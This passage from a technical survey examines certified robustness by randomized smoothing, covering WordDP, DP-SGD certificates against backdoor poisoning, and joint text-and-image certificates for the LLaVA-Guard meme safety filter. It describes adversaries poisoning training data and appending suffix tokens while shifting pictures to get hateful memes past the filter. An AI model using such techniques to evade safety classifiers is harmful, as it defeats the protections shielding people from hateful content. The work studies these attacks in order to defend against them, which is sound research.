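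A family of f-divergences avoids this loss. For each ε, the value δ(ε) is an f-divergence with g(x) = max(0, x − e^ε), and these values together give the exact bound. Each g has a corner at the likelihood ratio e^ε, so it can separate the regions on either side. The Rényi divergences average smoothly over all ratios, so they don't separate those regions sharply.

### WordDP and its candidate sentences

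Wang and colleagues applied the PixelDP argument to synonym attacks in 2021, treating each word of a sentence as a record. Their method, WordDP, simulates the exponential mechanism, which scores every candidate on a finite list and draws higher-scoring candidates more often.

The candidates are all sentences that differ from the input in at most r words, each replaced by a synonym. A candidate's score u is e^(−d), where d is the sum of the absolute differences between the base classifier's outputs on the candidate and on the input. Sentences that the base classifier treats like the input therefore get high scores. WordDP draws a candidate with probability proportional to

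exp(ε·u / (2·(1 − 1/e))),

where 1 − 1/e is the largest change in score that Wang and colleagues allow for. With δ = 0, the certification condition is p > e^(2ε)·p₂.

Computing the exact probabilities would require running the model on every candidate, and the number of candidates is often extremely large. WordDP instead draws candidates uniformly and weights them by the exponential above, which requires only one model run per draw and one on the input.

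The guarantee assumes that the clean and attacked sentences have the same candidates, which is generally false. Suppose each word of the five-word review has exactly one synonym and r = 1. The clean review has six candidates, itself and five versions with one word swapped. After an attacker swaps one word, the new review also has six candidates, but the two sets share only the clean review and the attacked one.

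Suppose the base classifier labels the six original candidates positive and every other sentence negative. The clean vote is unanimous, so the condition certifies it for every ε. Under attack, four of the six candidates are negative. The two positive ones are weighted more heavily because the attacked review is itself positive, but only by a factor of 1.41 at ε = 0.5, so the negative label wins.

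The assumption does hold if r covers every replaceable word. Wang and colleagues assume that all words in a synonym set share the same synonym set, so both sentences then have every combination of synonyms as candidates.

Two other errors in the proof are harmless once the candidates agree. The proof takes the sum of absolute differences between two lists of label probabilities to be at most 1, but it can be as large as 2. The proof also uses the same normalising constant for both sentences, although the constant depends on the input. But the method WordDP actually runs never normalises its weights, and an attack can change a candidate's weight by a factor of at most e^(0.68ε), which is below the e^ε that the certificate allows for.

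The confidence interval needs a correction. Its width is right for outputs between 0 and 1, but the weights can raise the outputs as high as e^(0.79ε), which is 2.2 at ε = 1, so the margin must grow by the same factor.

In the 2021 experiments, Wang and colleagues used an LSTM, an older type of network for text, and attacked it with PWWS, an automated search for synonyms that make the classifier err. The share of certified film reviews fell to almost zero at an ε of about 1.5. This is plausible, since the condition at that ε requires p to be 20 times p₂. They also measured how often the classifier was right on attacked texts whose clean versions had a certificate. The best values were 97.2% for film reviews and 71.9% for news articles, compared with 72.7% and 64.7% for SAFER.

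The 71.9% is hard to reconcile with a valid certificate. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy on clean texts was close to 100% and that the attacks stayed within the certified number of words, so nearly all certified articles should have kept the right label. The cause may be that PWWS takes its substitutes from the dictionary WordNet, including some outside the synonym sets that the certificate covers.

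### Adding up noise over thousands of training steps

Differential privacy is more practical than lists of regions when a system uses noise in many places. In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters both the training data and the test input, for example by planting a trigger that the trained model will recognise. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* certifies against such attacks by adding noise to both. It combines the noise through the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which privacy researchers call the privacy loss.

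For independent sources of noise, the likelihood ratios multiply, so the privacy losses add. The distribution of the total loss is the convolution of the separate distributions. With flipped bits, for example, each changed bit has a loss of ln 4 with probability 0.8 and −ln 4 with probability 0.2. Adding the losses of r changed bits gives the r + 1 regions and their binomial probabilities.

For more complicated noise, the method puts each loss distribution on a grid and rounds so that the profile is never too low. It then computes ρ from the profile and applies the usual runner-up rule.

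The main application is DP-SGD, a method for training differentially private models. At every training step, it includes each example with a small probability γ, shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit, and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ times that limit. The trained model is therefore a random function of the training set, and smoothing means taking a vote over many models trained this way. The CIFAR-10 experiments used σ = 3 and γ = 128/50,000 and started from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

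At these settings, one step behaves almost like Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ/γ, or about 1,170. Eight passes over the data take about 3,125 steps, and the combined effect of independent Gaussian steps grows with the square root of their number. Adding or removing r training examples then amounts to a single shift of about 0.048r standard deviations. By this approximation, a label with p = 0.99 withstands about 48 added or removed examples, if nobody has tampered with the pretraining data. Longer training lets the altered examples influence more steps, which shrinks the certified radius.

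On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the new certificates for DP-SGD improved on earlier ones that used Rényi divergences. Shijie Liu and colleagues, who published the earlier method in 2023, mistakenly assumed that r changed examples could move the sum of clipped gradients no further than one example can, when r examples can move it r times as far. Correcting this divides the noise level by r, so the earlier radii were too large. The 2026 experiments also compare the new certificates with those from a corrected version of the earlier method.

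Certifying additions and removals separately gives a stronger result than certifying them with a single profile. Suppose that the smoothing keeps a random ten elements from a collection of 100, and that an attacker either inserts three elements or deletes three. Certified separately, insertion requires p above 0.681 and deletion requires p above 0.637, so p above 0.681 is enough for both. A single profile for both attacks must take the larger δ at every ε. The resulting bound is convex, because it is a maximum of straight lines, but the lower of the two separate bounds is not convex. The combined profile therefore gives a weaker bound and requires p above 0.769.

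*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* also gives an exact formula for Deep Partition Aggregation, a 2021 defence by Levine and Feizi. This defence splits the training set into N parts by a fixed rule, trains one model on each part and takes a vote. Choosing one of these models at random acts like masking with Δ = r/N, if each of the r changes affects one part. (If the rule assigns examples by their content, replacing an example can affect two parts and must count as two changes.) Let ρ_b be the bound for whatever noise the defender adds to the test input. Against both attacks together, the bound is

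ρ(p) = (1 − r/N) · ρ_b((p − r/N) / (1 − r/N))

for p of at least r/N, and zero below that. With N = 100, ten affected parts, a Gaussian shift of half a standard deviation at test time and p = 0.9, the label keeps at least 68.8% of the vote. The worst-case classifier first uses up the affected tenth of the models, at no cost, and then faces the ordinary Gaussian problem on the rest.

Another experiment lets the attacker slightly alter up to r training images instead of adding or removing them. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the images, which multiplies the profile of DP-SGD by a total variation distance. It is unclear from the theorem whether that distance refers to the change in one image or in all of them, but the proof works only if it refers to all of them. If 25 images each move by 0.2 standard deviations of the noise, their joint displacement is 1 standard deviation, and the correct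 multiplier is 0.38, rather than the 0.08 given by the displacement of a single image.

The approach is computationally demanding. A vote over DP-SGD models requires training many of them, although the defender can do this in advance and in parallel. A budget of r additions and removals also requires r + 1 separate certificates for each prediction, one for every way of splitting the budget between additions and removals.

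## Combining random token changes with Gaussian image noise

A caption and a picture that are each harmless can form a hateful meme together. An attacker trying to get such a meme past a safety filter can edit both, changing up to r text tokens and shifting the picture by a Euclidean distance of at most d. Delattre and colleagues derive a certificate against this joint attack. The defender randomly alters the tokens, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the picture, and has the base classifier label each noisy pair. The clean probability p is the fraction of these pairs that receive a given label.

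### Two certificates do not cover a joint attack

A certificate for text alone or for images alone holds only if the other input is unchanged. Delattre and colleagues point out that neither covers an attacker who changes both.

Suppose the text is a single symbol from an alphabet of two, the noise keeps it with probability 0.8, and d = σ. At p = 0.9, the label keeps at least 0.6 of the vote if only the symbol changes, and at least 0.61 if only the picture shifts. Both certificates hold, but if the attacker changes the symbol and the picture together, the label may keep as little as 0.325 of the vote.

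Because the two kinds of noise are independent, the likelihood ratio of a noisy pair is the product of the text's ratio and the picture's ratio. Under the greedy rule, the worst-case classifier's cut-off for the picture therefore depends on the symbol. Let u be the displacement of the noisy picture along the direction of the attack. The classifier returns the label when u is below 2.80σ if the pair contains the original symbol, and when u is below 0.03σ if it contains the attacker's symbol.

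Separate thresholds for the symbol and the picture cannot reproduce this rule. If a base classifier tests the two independently and returns the label only when both pass, the label keeps at least 0.57 of the vote. A bound computed over only such classifiers would therefore certify the label even though it can lose the vote.

The two separate bounds can still be chained. The text bound guarantees 0.6 after the symbol changes, and applying the image bound to 0.6 gives 0.23. This is valid but lower than 0.325, because chaining allows a different worst-case classifier at each step. In this example, chaining certifies a majority if p exceeds 0.960, while the joint bound only requires p to exceed 0.951.

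### From the joint ratio to the bound

We start with a single attacked text. Let P₁(z) and Q₁(z) be the probabilities of the altered text z given the clean and the attacked text, and let c(z) = Q₁(z)/P₁(z) be its inverse likelihood ratio. Suppose the attack shifts the image by a distance d and the Gaussian noise has standard deviation σ. A noisy image displaced by u from the clean image, measured along the direction of the attack, then has inverse likelihood ratio exp((2du − d²)/(2σ²)). The inverse likelihood ratio of the text and image together is the product of the two.

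For a given z, the pair costs at most t exactly when u ≤ d/2 + (σ²/d)·ln(t/c(z)). Under the clean input, u is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so the clean probability that a pair costs at most t is

F(t) = Σ P₁(z) · Φ( d/(2σ) + (σ/d)·ln(t/c(z)) ).

F is the distribution function of the joint cost. It is continuous and strictly increasing, so exactly one threshold t* satisfies F(t*) = p. A program can find t* by bisection.

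The worst-case classifier returns the label on every pair that costs at most t*. Under attack, the mean of u is d instead of 0, which changes the sign of the first term inside Φ:

ρ(p) = Σ Q₁(z) · Φ( −d/(2σ) + (σ/d)·ln(t*/c(z)) ).

If the program uses the lower end of its final interval for t*, the bound comes out slightly too low but never too high.

A shorter shift d′ can do no more damage than d. Scaling the displacement u by d′/d and adding fresh noise to restore the standard deviation to σ gives exactly the distributions for a shift of d′. A base classifier could include this step, so any damage possible at d′ is also possible at d. Delattre and colleagues prove the same result by showing that a longer shift spreads the costs further apart.

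The last step minimizes ρ(p) over all texts the attacker can reach. Under masking and uniform substitution, all attacks on r tokens have the same costs, so one calculation per r is enough, and the sums run over regions instead of individual texts. The result lists the largest certified shift d for each number of changed tokens.

### Why the ties disappear

With text alone, the greedy rule may have to split a region. With image noise added, copies with the same text have different noisy pictures and therefore different likelihood ratios. For each text, the pictures whose ratio is exactly t* lie on a flat surface perpendicular to the attack, which has probability zero under Gaussian noise. The worst-case classifier is therefore a yes-or-no rule, and ρ is a smooth curve instead of a chain of straight segments.

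This requires d to be positive. If the picture does not shift, every noisy picture has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the ties return. Even then, a yes-or-no classifier can return the label on any fraction of a tied region by basing its answer on the noise in the picture. Chen and colleagues improve the text bound somewhat by considering only yes-or-no classifiers, but this improvement is unavailable once the classifier also receives a noisy picture.

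### Independent masking

If the noise masks each token with probability β, the overlap for r changed tokens is w = β^r. Texts that show an original token at a changed position have total clean probability 1 − w and cost nothing, whatever the picture. The greedy rule takes them first. The rest of p, which is p − 1 + w, must come from the texts that mask all r changed positions. These have total probability w under both inputs, so only the picture distinguishes clean from attacked pairs. Within this group, the rule faces the ordinary Gaussian problem with clean probability (p − 1 + w)/w. Hence, for p above 1 − w,

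ρ(p) = w · Φ( Φ⁻¹((p − 1 + w)/w) − d/σ ),

and for smaller p the bound is zero.

Masking does not quite meet the general theorem's conditions, because Delattre and colleagues assume that the clean text can produce every copy that the attacked text can, and a masked copy may show an attacker's token. This is harmless because such copies have zero probability under the clean text, so the worst-case classifier does not assign them the label. The theorem also needs a small correction when p is at or below 1 − w, because F then stays above p and no positive threshold exists.

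For β = 0.9, r = 3 and p = 0.95, the overlap is 0.9³ = 0.729. If the image is unchanged, the bound is 0.95 − (1 − 0.729) = 0.679. If the image also shifts by half a standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, the Gaussian bound lowers 0.679/0.729 = 0.931 to 0.838, so the label's probability is at least 0.729 · 0.838 = 0.611. Applying the separate bounds in sequence, image first, gives 0.603, so the joint calculation improves the bound by only 0.008 in this case.

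*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* derived the same formula in 2023 for a different kind of attack. There, the defender selects pixels at random and adds Gaussian noise only to those, and w is the probability of selecting every pixel that the attacker changed. Solved for the shift, the majority condition is

d < σ · ( Φ⁻¹((p − 1 + w)/w) − Φ⁻¹(1/(2w)) ).

The table applies both formulas to masked text with β = 0.9 and p = 0.95.

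| Changed tokens r | Bound, picture unchanged | Bound at d = 0.5σ | Largest certified shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.874 | 1.64σ |
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.777 | 1.45σ |
| 2 | 0.760 | 0.689 | 1.24σ |
| 3 | 0.679 | 0.611 | 1.00σ |
| 4 | 0.606 | 0.541 | 0.72σ |
| 5 | 0.540 | 0.478 | 0.35σ |
| 6 | 0.481 | below one half | none |

### Census records and memes

Delattre and colleagues first tested the certificate on the Adult census data, where a linear classifier predicts a person's income bracket from numbers, such as age, and categories, such as occupation. The noise replaced each category with probability 0.25. For attacks that changed no categories, they correctly classified more than 30% of the records and certified them against a shift of 1.9 in the standardised numbers. For attacks that changed two categories, they could not certify any record against a shift larger than 0.75.

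The main experiment uses LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels a text and a picture "safe" or "unsafe" according to a written policy. The inputs are memes from the Hateful Memes collection, with the captions erased from the pictures and supplied as separate text. The experiment keeps only the 400 pairs that LLaVA-Guard labeled unsafe when given the text and picture together but safe when given each separately. The attacker tries to make the filter label such a pair safe by appending tokens to the text and altering the picture.

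The noise replaced each token in the appended part with probability 0.25, and a denoising model cleaned the noisy images before LLaVA-Guard received them. Each certificate used 10,000 noisy pairs and holds with 99% confidence. A pair counted as detected if "unsafe" received at least 0.000046 of the smoothed classifier's vote, the same threshold Chen and colleagues used. The averages below cover about 100 memes for which at least one method produced a certificate.

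| Certificate | Image shift | Appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint | 3.76 | 3.07 |

In the last row, the shift of 3.76 is for one appended token, while 3.07 is the average of the largest certified number of tokens, so the two numbers do not describe a single attack. At that largest number, the average certified shift was 3.21. Requiring protection against both changes therefore reduced the image radius by about a fifth.

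The low threshold accounts for most of these radii. The image radius for a threshold τ is σ·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). At σ = 1 and τ = 0.000046, the second term contributes 3.91. A meme that gets only half of the clean vote, and so has a radius of zero under the majority rule, would still be certified against a shift of 3.91.

Chen and colleagues calibrated this threshold on harmless text prompts with other detectors, so it does not show how often LLaVA-Guard flags harmless memes under this noise. As with text alone, reliably detecting a share that small would take about 100,000 noisy copies of each meme.

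An attack experiment also shows how weak a guarantee this threshold gives. Delattre and colleagues attacked 20 memes by alternately searching for harmful suffix tokens and adjusting the picture. Within the certified budgets, the "safe" share rose to an average of 74%, and with four more tokens than certified it rose to 90%. Neither comes close to the 99.995% needed to break a certificate, but a filter with a majority vote would already have let a typical attacked meme through. (They also describe these percentages as the fraction of trials that crossed the threshold, which can't be right, since the certificates would then have failed.)

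More text noise certified more tokens for fewer memes, at σ = 1:

| Replacement probability | Average tokens | Average shift at that number of tokens | Memes certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.29 | 4.99 | 82.35% |
| 0.25 | 3.07 | 3.21 | 70.59% |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 3.24 | 58.82% |
| 1 | 8.00 | 4.57 | 41.18% |

In the last row, the noise replaces every appended token, so the attacker's suffix hardly affects the noisy copies. Delattre and colleagues did not try more than eight tokens. All four percentages of certified memes are multiples of 1/17, so the table may cover as few as 17 memes.

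The certificate is much weaker if the attacker can change any token of the text, with an average text budget of 1.02 tokens for text-only smoothing and 0.33 for the joint certificate. Delattre and colleagues attribute this to the memes, since one word often determines whether a meme is hateful. They give the example of the caption "Look how many people love you", whose meaning changes if "love" becomes "hate". The text noise is also partly responsible. When it covers the whole text at a rate of 0.25, smoothed accuracy drops to 32% even without image noise, compared with 95% when it covers only the appended part.

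The experiment was repeated without retuning on MM-SafetyBench, a public test set for models that take text and pictures. Only 7.5% of its 1,680 samples paired text and a picture that were each safe alone but unsafe together. For these samples, the average certified budgets were 3.62 tokens for the text and a shift of 3.37 for the picture.

Computing the full list of certified pairs took about 500 seconds per meme on an H100 GPU, compared with 156 seconds for image-only smoothing. Nearly all of that time was spent running LLaVA-Guard, and finding the thresholds added less than a second.

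### Subsampling the same memes

MMCert, which runs the base classifier on random subsets of each modality, could in principle protect the same filter. Delattre and colleagues tested this kind of subsampling on about 100 memes that LLaVA-Guard flagged when given the whole meme. They sampled text tokens and image patches independently and ran 10,000 copies per setting.

| Fraction kept | Average "unsafe" share | Memes above the threshold |
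|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 100 of 100 |
| 50% | 0.120 | 0 of 100 |
| 20% | 0.056 | 0 of 100 |
| 10% | 0.033 | 0 of 100 |
| 5% | 0.018 | 0 of 100 |

Smaller patches did not help, and neither did keeping all of one modality and a fifth of the other. The label depends on particular words combined with particular parts of the picture. If the defender keeps half of each modality, only a quarter of the copies contain both a given decisive word and a given decisive patch. Gaussian noise leaves a blurred version of the whole picture, and noise on the appended tokens leaves the caption intact.

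However, the zeros cannot be based on the threshold of 0.000046. If the average share is 0.120, at least one meme must have a share that high, more than 2,000 times the threshold. The comparison must have used a much higher threshold, presumably one half, so the test was stricter for subsampling than for the joint certificate.

At the lower threshold, subsampling could certify some attacks on the text. If a caption has ten tokens, the defender keeps five, and the attacker appends three, the insertion bound multiplies the clean share by C(10, 5)/C(13, 5) = 0.196, so a meme with an "unsafe" share of 0.12 keeps at least 0.023. But subsampling cannot certify the joint attack at any threshold, because a slight shift of the whole picture changes every patch. The clean and attacked inputs then have no subsampled copies in common unless the defender discards the whole picture.

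## What tightness means and how the bounds can be improved

A bound is tight if some base classifier consistent with the stated information attains it. No stronger bound can then be proved from that information, although the actual base classifier may be far more robust than the bound guarantees. Tightness depends on how fully the smoothing distribution is described, what information about the base classifier is used, and which functions are allowed as base classifiers.

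For four flipped bits, the full smoothing distribution gives a majority threshold of 0.9928, while Rényi divergences give at best 0.9978. The difference is due entirely to summarising the noise with divergences instead of using its full distribution. A certificate can also be weaker because it ignores the rival labels, so the majority rule is tight only for two labels, as both Lee et al. and Bojchevski et al. note. Restricting the set of allowed functions raises the bound, for example when the base classifier receives Gaussian noise rounded to bits.

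The bound ρ(p) is tight because the greedy solution is itself an allowed base classifier. The reason given in both papers, that the real base classifier satisfies the constraint, shows only that the bound is valid. Lee and colleagues use "exact" for a stronger property, a certificate that holds if and only if no attack within the budget succeeds. For an unsmoothed linear classifier and Euclidean attacks, the exact certified radius is the distance from the input to the decision boundary.

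### The dispute over masking

Bojchevski and colleagues criticise certificates based on masking and on f-divergences for giving up tightness. This is right for a single f-divergence, which summarises the noise. It is wrong for masking if "tight" means tight for masking noise given the clean probability p, because the greedy solution attains p − Δ, as Chen and colleagues also prove for independent masking.

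The criticism may have arisen because Levine and Feizi derived their bound from the law of total probability and did not discuss tightness. It could also be about the choice of noise, since uniform substitution often gives a stronger guarantee than masking at the same p and keep rate. But that is a difference between two smoothing distributions, and it was negligible in Bojchevski and colleagues' own experiment on word lists.

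### Base classifiers that answer only yes or no

The greedy rule may have to split a copy, which a deterministic base classifier cannot do. If the proof covers only deterministic classifiers, each copy must be entirely in or out of the knapsack, and the problem becomes a 0–1 knapsack. Chen and colleagues solve it with dynamic programming, which builds the solution from solutions to smaller problems.

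The program keeps a list of the total clean probabilities that some set of copies can reach. For each total w, it stores the lowest attacked probability of any such set, B(w). It starts with B(0) = 0 and goes through the copies one at a time. For a copy z and each total w already on the list, it may leave z out or include it:

B(w + P(z)) ← the smaller of B(w + P(z)) and B(w) + Q(z).

B(w) is infinite for any total w not yet on the list. After the last copy has been processed, the bound is the smallest B(w) with w at least the lower confidence limit on p.

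The three-copy example has clean probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and attacked probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

| Copy added | New totals | Lowest attacked probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.3 and 0.5 |
| C | 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.7 and 1.0 |

If the lower limit on p is 0.8, only totals of 0.9 and 1.0 qualify, so the bound is 0.5, while the fractional solution gives 0.4. If the lower limit is 0.65, the bound is still 0.5, but the fractional solution gives 0.25.

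The second case shows why the program has to consider every total above the limit. The nearest total, 0.7, has an attacked probability of 0.7, but the total of 0.9 has an attacked probability of only 0.5. The scaling argument that proves the fractional bound never falls as p grows doesn't work here, because scaling a yes-or-no function produces fractions.

The running time grows with the number of copies times the number of reachable totals. There can be a different total for every subset of the copies, and the number of copies is exponential in the input length, so the program is usable only for tiny examples or highly structured noise.

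The 0–1 bound can improve only slightly on ρ(p). The greedy rule can take copies within a region in any order, so it needs to split at most one. Taking that copy whole gives a yes-or-no function with a clean probability of at least p, and raises the attacked vote by at most that copy's attacked probability. The 0–1 bound therefore exceeds ρ(p) by no more than the probability of one copy, which is less than 10⁻²⁷ for a 200-word text with 20 words kept.

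Chen and colleagues use the fractional solution in all their reported certification experiments. Their detectors would need a change to meet the yes-or-no assumption anyway, because a diffusion model restores each noisy copy by random sampling. The same copy can be labelled unsafe on one run and safe on the next.

### Rounding and the "almost tight" certificate

When a defender keeps k of n positions, all C(n, k) copies are equally likely, so the knapsack can be solved without a dynamic program. The clean probability under a deterministic base classifier is also a multiple of 1/C(n, k), so Jia and colleagues round the lower limit on p up to the next multiple and the upper limits on the rivals' shares down to the previous one.

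Suppose the defender shows the base classifier one word of a five-word text, so n = 5 and k = 1. There are five copies, so p must be a multiple of 0.2. A lower limit of 0.65 therefore implies that p is at least 0.8. One changed word gives Δ = 0.2, so the bound is 0.6 rather than 0.45, and the majority rule certifies the label.

Rounding matters only for inputs this small. A 100-word text has about 17 trillion copies that keep ten words, so rounding raises the limit by less than 6·10⁻¹⁴. Rounding also requires a deterministic base classifier, whereas the unrounded bound holds for a random one too.

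The theorem of Jia and colleagues covers the guarantee that a label stays among the m most frequent. Let p̂ be the rounded lower limit on its clean share. Take the m rivals with the largest upper limits, and let S_t be the sum of the rounded limits of the t weakest among them. The certified radius is the largest r for which

p̂ − Δ > the minimum over t = 1, …, m of (S_t + Δ)/t.

The minimum is needed because an attacker has to raise all m rivals above the label, and the weakest may be the hardest to raise. Suppose m = 2, Δ = 0.1, and the two strongest rivals have 0.30 and 0.05 of the vote. Averaging over both gives a limit of (0.35 + 0.1)/2 = 0.225, but the weaker rival cannot rise above 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15 even if it gets the whole shifted share. Since the label itself can lose up to 0.1, it stays in the top two if p̂ exceeds 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.25. Using the average alone would require p̂ to exceed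 0.225 + 0.1 = 0.325.

For m = 1, if an attacker may change at least one position more than the certified radius, some base classifier consistent with the limits loses the label or ends in a tie. For m > 1, Jia and colleagues prove this only for two or more additional positions. The "almost" in their title refers to the case of exactly one additional position, which the theorem neither certifies nor rules out.

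The gap arises because whole copies have to be divided among several rivals. To push a label out of the top two, a worst-case classifier has to raise two rivals to the same level, but three copies cannot be divided equally between them. Under Gaussian noise, a region with exactly the required probability always exists. Jia and colleagues have to use regions with slightly less probability, so they lose one step in the proof.

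The theorem also requires at least k + 1 positions to remain unchanged at the certified radius. The limits for the label and its m strongest rivals must add up to at most 1, and the limits for all labels must add up to at least 1. Otherwise, a base classifier with the required shares may not exist.

### RanMASK's conditional factor

Although p − Δ is tight when p is the only thing known, a certificate can go beyond it with more information. RanMASK, the 2023 masking defence by Zeng and colleagues, multiplies Δ by a conditional probability. Let q be the label's share of the vote among the clean copies that show at least one changed position. Splitting the clean vote by whether a copy shows such a position gives

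p = (share of all copies that have the label and hide every changed position) + q·Δ.

The attack does not alter copies that hide every changed position. The label's share after the attack is therefore at least

p − q·Δ.

This bound is correct and never below p − Δ. Chen and colleagues point out that it is consistent with their tightness result, which assumes that p is the only constraint on the base classifier.

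Because q depends on which positions the attacker chooses, a valid certificate needs an upper bound on q that holds for every set of r positions. *MaskPure* (2024), another defence based on random masking, instead sets the factor approximately equal to p, as *CluCERT* does, and describes this as following Zeng and colleagues. It estimates p by sampling, which does not bound q over all attacks.

Using p to estimate q looks reasonable because, when the number of kept positions is fixed, p is exactly the average of q over all sets of r positions. Every copy then has the same probability Δ of showing at least one of r randomly chosen positions, so whether it shows one is independent of its label. Replacing q with p amounts to assuming that the attacker picks positions at random.

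A real attacker can look for the positions with the largest q. In the 100-word text with ten words kept and three changed, Δ = 0.2735. Suppose the base classifier returns the label whenever it sees at least one of three decisive words, and also on enough other copies to bring p to 0.70. With the factor set to p, the bound is 0.70 · 0.7265 = 0.509, which certifies the label. But q is 1 for the three decisive words, so an attacker who replaces them with words that point to another label leaves the original one with 0.70 − 0.2735 = 0.4265 of the vote.

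A defender could use the identity safely by estimating, for each set of r positions, the share of copies that have the label and hide the whole set. The smallest of these shares is a lower bound on the attacked vote. The copies already sampled provide the data, but the confidence limits must hold for all sets at once. A text of 100 words has 161,700 sets of three words. With 10,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a margin of 0.031 for all sets together, compared with 0.019 for a single set.

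However, the factor can improve the bound by at most Δ·(1 − p), because the average of q is p and the worst set therefore has a q of at least p. This limit is 0.027 in the example at p = 0.9. It is always zero at p = 1, so the factor cannot extend the largest radius that a unanimous vote certifies.

This also makes some published radii impossible to defend. On a collection of news articles, *MaskPure* reports a median certified radius of 1 for its own method with 10% of the words masked, and the same for RanMASK with 40% masked. At 40%, the changed word is visible in 60% of the copies, so at most 40% of the vote is safe, with or without the factor. At 60%, *MaskPure* reports a median of 2 for both methods, although the formula allows at most 1. Counting each radius one too high would explain all these figures.

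### How far the bounds are from the truth

In 2019, Lee and colleagues measured the shortfall directly on MNIST digits reduced to black and white by trying every possible change of one or two pixels. A digit has 784 variants that differ in one pixel and 306,936 that differ in two, which is near the limit of what a search can cover. Allowing three-pixel changes would add about 80 million more.

| Changed pixels | Certified accuracy | Accuracy found by exhaustive search |
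|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 77.4% | 92.6% |

The certificate fails to cover 3.3% of the images that are robust to a one-pixel change, measured as a share of all images, and 15.2% for two pixels, which is about a sixth of the robust images. The bound is tight in both rows, but at two pixels it must hold even for a base classifier that fails to predict the label mainly when both changed pixels have the attacker's values. A convolutional network trained on noisy digits is unlikely to depend so heavily on two particular pixels.

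One can compute the exact answer for classifiers that are simple enough, such as the decision trees that Lee and colleagues consider. These trees test one bit at each node and use no bit more than once. With a flip probability of 1 − α, the noisy copy follows the branch for the clean bit with probability α and the other branch with probability 1 − α. The label's probability at a node is therefore the average of its probabilities at the two children, weighted by α and 1 − α, so one can compute p without sampling.

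The same structure makes it possible to find the worst attack. Let v(i, r) be the lowest share that an attacker with budget r can force at node i. Let A be the child for the clean bit and B the other child. The attacker can leave the bit at this node alone, which gives

α·v(A, s) + (1 − α)·v(B, r − s),

or change it, which costs one unit of budget and swaps the weights:

(1 − α)·v(A, s) + α·v(B, r − 1 − s).

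The value v(i, r) is the smallest result over both options and every split s of the budget. The two subtrees share no bits, so a change in one cannot affect the other, and the program can work upward from the leaves.

One example is a tree on three bits with α = 0.8. It checks the first bit, then the second if the first has its clean value and the third otherwise. It returns the label if the last bit checked has its clean value. On the clean input, the label's probability is 0.8. The worst single change is to the second bit, which lowers this probability to 0.8 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.32. The general bound for one flipped bit at p = 0.8 is only 0.2, because it must also hold for a base classifier that looks only at the changed bit.

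Lee and colleagues tested this on Bace, a dataset that describes each molecule with 1,024 bits, each recording whether a chemical substructure is present. Across the training data, the exact lower bound on the vote exceeded the general one by an average of 0.358 for one changed bit and 0.402 for two. Both differences are large relative to the majority threshold of 0.5. These gains do not carry over to neural networks, which have no such division into independent subtrees.

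### Adding information about the base classifier

An idealised detector shows how much a certificate can understate robustness when it uses only p. Suppose 16 tokens of a long request carry its harmful intent, and the detector flags every copy in which at least one of them is visible and intact. If the noise masks each token with probability 0.25, the detector flags all but a fraction 0.25¹⁶ of the copies. The masking bound at Chen and colleagues' threshold of 0.000046 then certifies seven changed tokens, since 0.25⁷ is above the threshold and 0.25⁸ is below it. But even after an attacker has replaced 15 of the 16 tokens, the detector still flags 75% of the copies, because the last token is visible in them.

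Chen and colleagues observed such a gap for the requests they repeated five times. By their annotation, the meaning of these prompts allowed an average radius of 14.60 tokens. The certificate reached 6.62 when the noise replaced a quarter of the tokens, and could have reached at most 7.96 with the highest p they considered possible. They attribute most of the gap to noise that treats all tokens alike. However, the idealised detector withstands 15 changes under such noise, which suggests another cause. The certificate cannot show this robustness because p alone does not determine how the detector behaves once some tokens have changed.

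One remedy, suggested by Chen and colleagues, is to allow only Lipschitz continuous functions, whose output can change only at a limited rate. If changing one visible word in a copy alters the base classifier's score by at most L, and k of n words are visible and r are changed, then a copy contains r·k/n visible changed words on average, so the smoothed score falls by at most L·r·k/n. For the 100-word text with ten words kept, L = 0.2 and p = 1, the score stays above one half for up to 24 changed words, compared with six without the restriction. But the defender would have to prove the value of L for the network, which requires the analysis of its layers that smoothing was meant to avoid. A classifier that outputs only yes or no cannot have an L below 1 unless its output never changes.

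Chen and colleagues also propose measuring the vote on several reference inputs. The certificate would then minimise the attacked vote over all functions that reproduce every measured value, not only p. This is a linear program if the functions may take fractional values and an integer program if their values must be 0 or 1. With more than one constraint, sorting by likelihood ratio is no longer enough to find the minimum, and Chen and colleagues leave practical algorithms to future work.

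Even a simple use of reference inputs can improve the bound. With a flip probability of 0.2 and p = 0.9, the general bound for two changed bits is 0.30. If the defender also knows that the vote is 0.9 after the first of those bits has changed, the bound only has to cover the second change, and it rises to 0.60.

A defender could certify a 784-pixel digit against any two pixel changes by measuring the vote on the clean image and on 783 of its one-pixel variants. Every pair of pixels includes at least one of the 783 changed in those variants, so a vote above 0.875 on each measured image would be enough, whereas the clean image alone needs a vote above 0.96875. The confidence limits would have to hold for all 784 votes together. Text would need many more variants because each position has many possible replacements. A ten-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,257 would need more than 450,000,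 each with its own sample of noisy copies.
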